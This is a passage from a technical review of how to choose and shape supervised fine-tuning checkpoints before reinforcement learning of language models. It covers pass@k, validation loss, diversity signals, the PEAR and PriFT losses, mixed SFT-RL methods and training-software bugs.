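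The experiment by Deng and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because adding failed attempts and reflection to the demonstrations raised their model's maths scores. But it compared two kinds of demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the habit would make later RL more effective.

R1-Zero developed these habits through RL without demonstrations. Its use of "wait" during reflection rose suddenly partway through training, and it reconsidered earlier steps more often. RL could strengthen these habits because they already appeared in some responses. Fine-tuning before RL matters more for a model that almost never rechecks its work.

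### When SFT adds little or gets in the way

If a model already earns reward on a reasonable share of tasks, SFT helps less and may narrow what RL explores. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and the demonstrations contain only one of them. If SFT reduces the other method's probability to 0.1%, that method will appear in only about 0.8% of groups of eight samples. SFT has then made reward for that method sparse, so RL will rarely discover it, even if it would eventually work better.

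The lower semantic scores for Qwen fit this account. Rombach and colleagues suggest that SFT tied the model to the chart patterns in its training data, while the original model already handled JSON well enough to begin RL. They didn't measure how varied the responses were during RL, so this remains a hypothesis.

DeepSeek's final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% compared with 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% compared with 75.8%). The cold start may have contributed, but the comparison can't establish this because the models' training differed in other ways. R1 also had the language reward and training on general tasks, and R1-Zero was allowed longer responses late in training than R1 was in its first RL stage.

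In smaller controlled tasks, the choice of SFT checkpoint also mattered. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on tasks such as combining four playing cards to make 24, then tested them with changed card values. RL recovered abilities lost during SFT only when it started from a middle range of checkpoints. They attribute the failures from earlier checkpoints to too few successful responses, and those from later checkpoints to too little exploration.

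A short pilot can show whether a warm start is likely to help. The developer samples eight responses to each of a few hundred training tasks, scores them with the planned reward and counts the tasks whose responses receive different scores. If the reward gives partial credit, the developer should also check that the higher-scoring responses are really better. If most tasks produce useful differences in score, the developer can try RL directly and compare it with a run that starts from SFT.

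If few groups are useful, the developer can use the failed responses to identify what the demonstrations need to teach. A travel-booking agent that misnames the date field needs examples of valid calls, while one that gives up when a flight is full needs examples of searching again. If the agent already books nearly every trip, the developer needs harder tasks rather than more demonstrations.

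## Choosing the checkpoint to hand to reinforcement learning

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after identical RL, models trained from stronger SFT checkpoints can end up well below those trained from weaker ones. An SFT score measures how often a model succeeds now, but RL can also build on behaviours the model produces only occasionally. The developer therefore needs a test that counts rare successes and takes much less compute than running RL from every checkpoint.

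### Pass@k and rare successes

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses to a task is correct. To estimate it, the developer samples $n$ responses to each task, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages the following over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct response. Suppose two models each answer the same two problems 16 times:

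| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 correct | 0 correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 correct | 2 correct | 0.44 | 0.72 |

On problem 2, model B has 14 wrong responses. Of the 1,820 ways to pick four responses from 16, 1,001 contain only wrong ones, so pass@4 is $1-1001/1820=0.45$. On problem 1 it is 0.999, and the average of the two is 0.72. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into $1-(1-p)^4$ is simpler and gives 0.41, but this method underestimates pass@4 on average because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$.

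Model A has the higher pass@1, but RL can do more with model B. GRPO learns from groups of responses that contain both successes and failures. If the observed rates are the true ones, model A never produces such a group on either problem. With groups of eight, model B produces one about 90% of the time on problem 1 and 66% of the time on problem 2. RL can then make model B's successful responses to problem 2 more likely, whereas model A can improve on that problem only if training on other problems helps.

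Sixteen samples are too few to be sure that model A can't solve problem 2. A model with a success rate of 17% would fail all 16 attempts about 5% of the time.

Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. A model that picks at random from four options has a pass@16 of 0.99. If an LLM judge accepts 5% of bad responses, a model that never responds well would have a pass@64 of 0.96. The measure is therefore most useful when answers are hard to guess and the checker is reliable. For a persona, it may mostly measure how often the judge makes mistakes.

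### Predicting the result in mathematics

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested which measurements taken after SFT predict the result of RL. They trained hundreds of models with SFT and GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, and the Qwen3 4B base model. All the training data were mathematical, and they averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks, from school word problems to olympiad questions.

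For the Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Repeated epochs were one reason. Mistral's score after SFT improved for up to four epochs on the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Still, with the same SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

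Short examples also made SFT scores misleading. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during SFT but often performed worse after RL than models trained on a random selection. The short solutions were easier to learn because they were closer to what the models already wrote. Data close to a model's own distribution can reduce forgetting, but this result suggests that it may also teach the model too little to prepare it for RL.

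For Qwen3, the best result after RL came from SFT on a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short solutions. Several other SFT datasets greatly improved its score before RL but left it worse after RL than skipping SFT would have. The candidates should therefore include the model without SFT. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues also support this in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, where applying RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining often matched SFT followed by RL.

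#### How well each measure ranked the models

Kang and colleagues used each measure to predict how the models would rank after RL, then compared the prediction with the actual ranking. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. In this comparison, the models differed in the number of SFT examples and epochs, but each model's examples came from one dataset.

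| Measure before RL | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Both alternatives ranked the models much better than pass@1. But these figures come from only 16 fine-tuned versions of Llama and 10 of Mistral, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right first choice. If a ranking of ten models swaps the best and third-best, its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.95. The team also reported the best result from at least four RL runs for each SFT recipe, so a developer who does only one run can expect more noise.

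The team also didn't test the predictors numerically on Qwen3, the model family whose SFT scores were least informative. They left it out of the correlations because its results after RL were much the same across many SFT runs.

Validation loss works for choosing a checkpoint even though it can rise while a model's accuracy improves. A likely reason is that the rise partly reflects the model dropping equally good alternatives, as with "takings" and "revenue" in the café example. This does no harm if the developer deploys the model as it is, but RL can only reinforce alternatives that it samples, so dropping them reduces what it can learn.

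#### When validation loss doesn't work

Validation loss is a fair way to compare candidates only when they trained on data from the same distribution. Suppose one model trains on short, routine solutions and another on long ones with several changes of approach. If each is tested on held-out examples from its own dataset, the first will probably have lower loss because its text is easier to predict. Testing both on short solutions would also favour the first model. Kang and colleagues therefore didn't use validation loss to compare datasets.

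In that comparison, pass@64 had a rank correlation with the result after RL of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, while pass@1 had 0.69 and 0.70. The candidates should still share a training loss, since pass@k doesn't always preserve their ranking when the losses differ.

A reasonable starting point is to set $k$ near the number of times the model will attempt each task during RL. Kang and colleagues ran RL for three epochs with 16 responses per problem, so the model attempted each problem 48 times, which is close to a $k$ of 64. If the model will attempt each task only eight times, pass@64 gives credit for successes that are unlikely to occur during RL.

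### Diversity as a stopping signal

Diversity is easier to track during SFT than pass@k, which requires sampling many responses and checking whether they are correct. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that the checkpoint with the best SFT score often wasn't the best starting point for RL. They attribute this to "distributional forgetting", in which the model drifts too far from the base model's distribution. This can happen before the usual signs of overfitting appear, so a developer who waits for those signs may stop training too late.

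They recommend choosing the checkpoint with the greatest diversity, using signals such as entropy and self-BLEU. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a text by how many short word sequences it shares with reference texts. To calculate self-BLEU, the developer samples several responses to one prompt, scores each against the others, and averages the scores. A high value means the responses are alike.

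A simplified version that counts only two-word sequences shows how this works. Suppose a model gives three short replies:

- "add the two totals"
- "add the two prices"
- "subtract rent from takings"

The first two replies each share two of their three word pairs with another reply, and the last shares none. Their scores are 0.67, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.44. If all three replies were identical, the average would be 1. The full measure usually combines sequences of one to four words and penalises very short replies.

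Neither signal measures whether the variety is useful. Ten responses can use different words for the same wrong method, and nonsense can be very diverse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, provide figures that show the difficulty. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and compared three checkpoints. The moderately trained one had completed 2 epochs and the overtrained one 32. The last column is the sum of pass@1 and the paper's figure for the gap between pass@1 and pass@k:

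| Checkpoint | Training loss | Entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderately trained | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Overtrained | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The overtrained model has the highest pass@1 by a small margin, and the undertrained model has the highest entropy. Of the three metrics, only pass@k ranks the moderately trained model first, and that model gained much more from RL than the overtrained one. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients, but its weights and reward changed less.

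Entropy is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a target. A sharp fall in entropy with little improvement in pass@1 suggests that the model is losing alternative answers. High entropy early in SFT, however, may only mean that the model hasn't learned the task yet.

#### Stopping token by token

Stopping training at one point treats every token alike, although a model may learn a fixed phrase long before it learns a difficult step. Li and colleagues therefore designed an Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, which reduces the weight of tokens in two ways, according to BestHub's summary of the work, *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*. A token in the demonstration gets less weight when the model already gives it a high probability, and later tokens get less weight when the model has been confident on average about the text so far.

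When a token already has a probability of 0.95, ordinary SFT still pushes it up with a strength of 0.05. Over many epochs, this small push drives the probability towards 1 and those of the alternatives towards 0. Giving such tokens a lower weight slows this down, while tokens the model hasn't learned still train at close to full strength. The entropy weighting that Diao and colleagues used to prevent forgetting differs because it also lowers the weight of unlikely tokens when the model is confident in another option.

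Li and colleagues report that stopping SFT at peak diversity gave better results after RL than choosing the checkpoint with the best SFT score, and that the new loss improved results further. According to BestHub, the tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and competition-style maths benchmarks. The results may not carry over to training for output formats, where the developer wants the model to be almost certain about most tokens.

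#### Repairing an overtrained checkpoint

A developer may have only an overtrained checkpoint, for example because a different team ran SFT and kept only the final weights. If the base model is still available, Liu and colleagues suggest blending the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, every weight moves halfway back to its value before SFT. The team found that this recovered most of the lost entropy and kept much of what SFT had taught. They then restored the base model's values for the neurons that contributed most to overconfident predictions. The complete method improved RL results on maths and agent tasks when training started from overtrained checkpoints. A blended checkpoint needs the same tests as any other candidate, since moving the weights back could also weaken a format or a refusal.

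### How much SFT to do first

Studies outside mathematics disagree about the best amount of SFT. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to navigate a simulated app in which each icon leads to another screen. SFT taught the agent which icons led where, along with some complete routes. The researchers then started RL from models with one to five epochs of SFT. The model with one epoch earned less reward at first but learned faster and finished with the highest reward. The researchers suggest that it had kept more diversity and had fewer fixed habits.

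Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that stopping too early can also prevent RL from working. They invented biographies and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two separate skills, recalling facts from its weights and finding facts in the prompt. RL then trained it on questions that needed both, such as naming the job of a person's business partner when the prompt identifies the person and the model has memorised the rest. They started RL from four points in the same SFT run:

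| SFT updates | Training loss | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same as at 3,000 |

By the last checkpoint, the model had nearly memorised its training data and its entropy had almost halved since the previous checkpoint, yet RL from there still worked. This is the clearest evidence against treating low entropy as a fault in itself.

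These results may differ because of what SFT had to teach and how similar the SFT and RL questions were, though the studies didn't test this explanation. In the biography experiment, the model needed to memorise facts that RL couldn't supply. RL also used a different kind of question from SFT, so memorised SFT answers didn't determine the model's answers to the new questions. In the maths experiments, SFT and RL used similar problems, and the model's confidence in one style of solution carried over directly to RL.

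| Study | Task | Best start for RL | Effect of more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (Mistral) | Maths | About 2 epochs | Higher SFT score, no better result after RL |
| Liu and colleagues | Maths | 2 epochs, compared with 32 | Smaller gain from RL |
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Screen navigation | 1 epoch | Lower final reward |
| Cheng and colleagues | Combining facts | Training loss of about 0.05 | Little change |

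These figures don't give a universal number of epochs, because one pass through a million examples changes a model far more than one pass through a thousand. A loss of 0.05 doesn't transfer between datasets either, because a model trained on free-form conversations may never reach it without memorising them.

The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests a simpler rule, starting RL once the loss and token accuracy (the share of tokens predicted correctly) level off. In its example, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 and token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Levelling off is a sensible sign that the model has learned the form of the task, but it can't show whether the model has kept several ways of solving it. A loss that levels off during one epoch can also fall again in the next as the model starts to memorise.

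#### The content of SFT can matter more than the amount

Cheng and colleagues also compared SFT on the two separate skills with SFT on the combined questions. The table gives accuracy on the combined task, first on familiar patterns of question and then on patterns that include a relation absent from the training questions:

| SFT data | Familiar, before RL | Unfamiliar, before RL | Familiar, after RL | Unfamiliar, after RL |
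|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 71.9% | 26.1% | 79.3% | 33.1% |
| Separate skills | 26.8% | 22.4% | 82.0% | 50.5% |

Before RL, the model trained on separate skills scored much worse, so a developer choosing by score would have rejected it. After RL, it was slightly better on familiar patterns and far better on unfamiliar ones. With a small Llama model, training on separate skills again gave better results on unfamiliar patterns, but SFT on combined questions remained better on familiar ones. The best starting point therefore also depends on which tasks the developer cares about.

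This experiment also shows a limit of pass@k. Kang and colleagues chose the measure partly because RL seems to teach a model to solve on the first attempt what it could already solve in many. That fits the model trained on combined questions, which could match its RL-trained version with 32 attempts per question. The model trained on separate skills remained well behind its RL-trained version even with 512 attempts, so its pass@k before RL would have understated how much RL could improve it.

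### A selection procedure and its cost

Suppose a developer is preparing the travel-booking agent for RL and has eight candidates, including the model without SFT. They can narrow the choice in these steps:

1. Remove candidates that fail fixed requirements, such as refusing dangerous requests or ending their responses. RL on bookings gives the model no direct reason to repair these faults.
2. Among candidates trained on the same dataset, remove any that have both a lower task score and a higher validation loss than another candidate.
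3. Take about 300 tasks similar to the RL tasks but not among them. Sample 128 responses to each, with the prompt template, temperature and length limit planned for RL.
4. Score the responses with the planned reward and calculate pass@1 and pass@k. Also count how many groups of the planned size would contain different rewards.
5. Rank the remaining candidates by pass@k. Read some successes on the hardest tasks to check that the agent really made the right booking and didn't exploit a gap in the checker.
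6. If two candidates are within the sampling error, prefer the one with less SFT, unless it lacks a skill that RL can't supply.
7. Run RL from the best two candidates and compare them on a test set that played no part in the selection.

Entropy and self-BLEU can help decide which checkpoints to include, but a clear difference in pass@k should take priority over them. When they conflict with pass@k, the developer should read the responses, because low diversity is sometimes desirable, as when a model always checks availability before booking.

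A very short RL run can be misleading in the last step, when two checkpoints remain. In the screen-navigation study, the checkpoint that eventually did better began with a lower reward, and Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest early on may not end up best. Short runs are useful for finding broken rewards or tool calls, but the last two checkpoints need enough training for their reward curves to level off.

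Sampling saves compute by replacing most of the RL runs. Each run by Kang and colleagues took up to five days on eight A100 GPUs, or 960 GPU hours. Running RL once from each of the eight candidates would take up to 7,680 GPU hours, and running it four times from each would take up to 30,720.

Sampling 128 responses to 300 tasks from all eight candidates produces 307,200 responses. If each has 2,000 tokens and eight processors together generate 10,000 tokens a second, this takes about 17 hours, or 137 processor hours. Two full RL runs add 1,920 processor hours, bringing the total to about 2,060, or 27% of the processor hours needed for one full RL run from every candidate. Sampling would take longer for an agent that has to wait for slow tools, but those delays would also slow every RL run.

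A developer deciding whether RL is worth its cost needs an estimate of the final model's score, which a ranking of the candidates doesn't give. To get one, they can run RL from three or more varied candidates and fit a straight line between pass@k and the final score. When Kang and colleagues fitted the line to three Llama models, pass@k explained an average of 80% of the variation in the other 13 models' results, compared with 48% for pass@1. The accuracy varied considerably with the choice of the three models, so a prediction from so few runs is a rough estimate.

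## Changing the fine-tuning loss or mixing the two stages

Selecting a checkpoint carefully helps only if SFT has produced a good one. Because most demonstrations are off-policy, SFT can train the model on continuations that it will rarely produce during RL. Some researchers change the SFT loss to give these continuations less weight. Others combine demonstrations and rewards in a single training stage.

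### How PEAR weights each token

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* introduces a weighted loss called PEAR. It uses importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. If a teacher writes a certain response 10% of the time and the student would write it 2% of the time, a weight of 0.2 makes the response count as often as it would in the student's own samples. PEAR applies this idea to each token:

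1. Divide the student's probability for the token by the teacher's: $\Delta_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_\beta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$.
2. Clip $\log\Delta_t$ to between −0.08 and 0.3, which keeps the ratio between 0.92 and 1.35.
3. Multiply the ratios of all the later tokens, with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.999 per token: $G_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j$. Then clip $\log G_t$ to between −10 and 5.
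4. Multiply each token's ordinary loss by its weight and add them up: $L=-\sum_t G_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. The software treats $G_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

A token's weight leaves out its own ratio. It depends on whether the student would be likely to continue from that token as the demonstration does. Here is a three-token response, ignoring the discount:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Ratio | Weight without clipping | Weight with clipping |
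|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without clipping, the first token's weight is $0.25\times1.2=0.30$. The student and teacher agree on that token, but it leads to a step the student would rarely take. The second token keeps a weight of 1.2, even though the student finds it unlikely, because its continuation is plausible. The weighted loss is

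$$0.30\times0.69+1.20\times1.61+1.00\times0.51\approx 2.65,$$

and the first token's share of the loss falls from 25% to 8%.

Clipping raises the 0.25 ratio to 0.92, so the effect disappears in a response this short. In a long response, 30 later tokens at the lower limit would reduce a weight to about 0.09. Without clipping, the products of the ratios would vary enormously, since 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.99 each give a weight of about 0.00004.

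A simpler variant gives every token in a response the same weight, which is the product of all its ratios. This variant helps explain why reweighting could prepare a model for RL. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Without clipping,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}R(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla P_\theta(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

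The PEAR team trained mainly on correct responses, which has the same effect as multiplying by $R$. On average, the SFT update then moves the student towards a higher success rate, as RL does, although clipping makes this only approximately true.

### How losses ranked before and after RL

The team fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 100,000 correct solutions to SynLogic puzzles, which a program generates and checks. They tried a range of losses, then ran the same RL from each checkpoint:

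| SFT loss | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@128 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.5% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary, with a light KL penalty | 10.0% | Not given | 42.8% |
| Only tokens above a probability cut-off | 20.0% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which penalises unlikely tokens less | 8.8% | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| PEAR | 20.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% |

Scores before RL were a poor guide to scores afterwards. The cut-off loss did badly before RL, but on a 4-billion-parameter model it rose from 33.8% to 58.8%, second only to PEAR. Pass@128 before RL didn't predict the ranking after RL either. Kang and colleagues had found pass@k much more reliable, but they compared models trained with the same loss.

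Some of these figures should be treated with caution. Ordinary SFT scored 27.5% with 8 attempts but 20.0% with 128, although extra attempts shouldn't lower the expected score if the puzzles and sampling settings are the same. Most scores differ by multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a standard error of nearly 6 points. PEAR's lead over the light KL penalty is much smaller than that error, and a second PEAR entry in the same results ended at only 22.5%. The comparison supports the claim that rankings change during RL more strongly than the claim that PEAR is the best loss.

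PEAR's largest gain on puzzles came when RL used a different collection, Enigmata. After RL, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% when it started from PEAR, 13.1% when it started from ordinary SFT and 2.8% with no SFT. For the 8-billion-parameter model, PEAR raised the score from 53.3% to 61.7%.

The most striking result in mathematics is for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning. After RL, its pass@8 on the 2025 AIME was 5% with ordinary SFT and 35% with PEAR. The competition has only 30 problems, so the average number solved rose from 1.5 to 10.5. The researchers think the gain was so large because the model and its training data were badly mismatched. But ordinary SFT seems to have damaged the model, because with it the model averaged only 14% over five maths benchmarks after RL, half the score of another Qwen model of the same size.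 PEAR raised the average of the other three models tested by 4 to 6 points, though the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 on the 2025 AIME stayed at 35%.

Weighting each token by its own ratio, instead of the ratios of later tokens, gave lower average maths scores than ordinary SFT on three of four model sizes, which supports PEAR's focus on later tokens. PEAR also requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. On SynLogic, PEAR still beat ordinary SFT when other Qwen3 models were used to estimate those probabilities, but the data also came from Qwen3. Demonstrations written by humans or generated by an unrelated model would be a harder test.

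### Staying closer to the starting model

Compared with ordinary SFT, PEAR moved the weights further, and the RL that followed changed them less. Two other methods are designed to limit how much SFT changes the model.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the starting model gave that token. An earlier method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), uses the current model's probability. DFT reinforces itself, because a token that becomes more likely also gets more weight. PriFT's token weights stay fixed throughout training.

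A variant called PriFT-mass keeps or drops each token according to its rank. It adds the starting probability of the demonstration's token to those of all other tokens that are no more likely, and keeps the token if the total is at least 0.5. If four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their totals are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the demonstration's token is kept only if it is one of the two most likely.

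These are the maths results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| SFT loss | Average accuracy before RL | Average accuracy after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| PriFT, by probability | 36.7% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

DFT scored 13 points higher than ordinary SFT before RL but 3 points lower afterwards, so the ranking reversed here too. PriFT gave the best average accuracy but didn't improve on ordinary SFT's pass@16. Ordinary SFT lowered the model's score from its original 29.9%, and RL then raised it. Comparing these results with RL run directly on the original model would show whether any of the SFT runs was worthwhile.

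Like entropy weighting, PriFT is a poor choice for changing a habit. When a model almost always opens with "Sure" and gives the opening brace a probability of 2%, PriFT weights the brace at 0.02, and PriFT-mass drops it altogether. PEAR would probably keep a useful weight on the brace if the student gave the rest of the record a fairly high probability.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects parts of the weight matrices instead of reweighting tokens. A singular value decomposition splits each original matrix $W_0$ into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ strongest output and input directions, the method adds

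$$\lambda\,\lVert U_k^\top(W-W_0)V_k\rVert_F^2$$

to the SFT loss. This is the sum of squared changes in how the matrix connects those directions. With $k=0$ it is ordinary SFT, and with every direction included it penalises any change to the weights.

With $k=768$, the method used 6% more GPU time than ordinary SFT. After RL, its average maths accuracy was 0.4 points higher than with ordinary SFT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 2.3 higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.2 higher on a 3-billion-parameter one. Scores outside maths rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points. On the smallest model, an SFT loss with importance weights had a higher pass@k in maths than this method (53.5% against 53.3%).

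### Combining demonstrations and rewards

Mixed methods use demonstrations during RL, so that a model can still learn from tasks it always fails. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, compare five:

- LUFFY adds expert responses to the groups that GRPO compares.
- ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT on problems the model couldn't solve.
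- SRFT applies both losses to each batch and adjusts their balance according to the model's entropy.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue.
- HPT uses SFT when every sampled response fails, and GRPO otherwise.

Yu and colleagues describe two other methods that follow a schedule. CHORD gradually shifts the weight from SFT to RL, and BRIDGE confines the SFT updates to small adapters.

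HPT is the easiest to work through. Suppose the travel-booking agent attempts three tasks eight times each:

| Task | Successes | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 3 | GRPO, with an advantage of 1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure |
| Trip with two connections | 0 | SFT on a demonstration |
| Return trip on a familiar route | 8 | GRPO, but every advantage is zero |

The share of updates that are SFT falls as the model improves, from about 92% at a success rate of 1% to almost none at 50%. However, a weak model has to generate eight failures before it learns from each demonstration, a step that a separate SFT stage avoids.

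### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

Papers on methods that mix SFT and RL commonly reported better results than SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues traced much of this apparent advantage to weak SFT baselines, and found that two software bugs had weakened several of them.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that several training programs use. To save GPU memory, developers can split a batch into pieces and run the optimizer, which updates the weights, on the CPU. DeepSpeed should pass the optimizer the total gradient from all the pieces, but with some settings it passed only the gradient from the first. If a batch of 64 examples was split into four pieces of 16, 48 examples had no effect on the update. The bug dates from September 2024, and DeepSpeed has since merged a fix.

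The other bug, in a training program called OpenRLHF, was faulty loss averaging across the pieces of a batch. Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each combination of fixes, and compared the average score on six benchmarks with that of separate training software, verl:

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
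| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores of the SFT baselines. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. Retraining with SRFT's baseline settings gave an average of 48.3, compared with 53.8 for the better settings.

With sound SFT, the two-stage method did best in mathematics. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it averaged 57.0, 3.8 points above SRFT, the strongest mixed method. On Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 43.7, 22.2 points above HPT. Llama knew less mathematics to begin with, so SFT made a bigger difference. After SFT, Llama started RL with about 60% of the possible reward, whereas LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% in 500 steps.

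Extra computation doesn't explain the result. A version with only 50 RL steps at a higher learning rate averaged 55.6 on Qwen. It took $3.63\times10^{19}$ operations, compared with $6.65\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT.

The exact margins are less certain. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Both scored below their published averages or results on most maths tests. The figures for SRFT and HPT come from their own papers, which used a simpler chat template on Llama. SRFT remained ahead on science and general-knowledge questions, at 62.5 against 59.9. Nobody in this comparison tried a mixed method after a sound SFT stage, where it might still help.

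The result may not hold beyond text models doing mathematics. Yu and colleagues cite research on models that also process images, where both SFT-then-RL and interleaved training could do worse than RL alone.

### Whether reweighted losses beat a corrected baseline

Limozin and colleagues didn't test PEAR, PriFT or Rotation-Preserving SFT. A software bug would probably distort these methods' comparisons with ordinary SFT less, since a reweighted loss and ordinary SFT can share the same training code and the bug would affect both. Poorly chosen settings are a bigger concern. Correcting SRFT's baseline settings added 5.5 points, about as much as PEAR gained on most of its maths models and more than Rotation-Preserving SFT gained on any.

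PEAR's maths experiments used one epoch and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a fifth of the rate in the corrected baseline. The models differ, so the rate wasn't necessarily too low. But after ordinary SFT and RL, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 35%, compared with 39% for the 4-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the settings didn't suit the larger model.

It is therefore unclear how much of each method's advantage after RL would remain if ordinary SFT used its own best learning rate and number of epochs. Yu and colleagues similarly call for re-evaluating SFT methods by their results after RL. The closest evidence on behavioural control is a test of PEAR on checkable instructions, where a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% after PEAR and RL, compared with 37.3% after ordinary SFT and RL. The gain is large, but it comes from one very small model and provides little evidence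 about personas.
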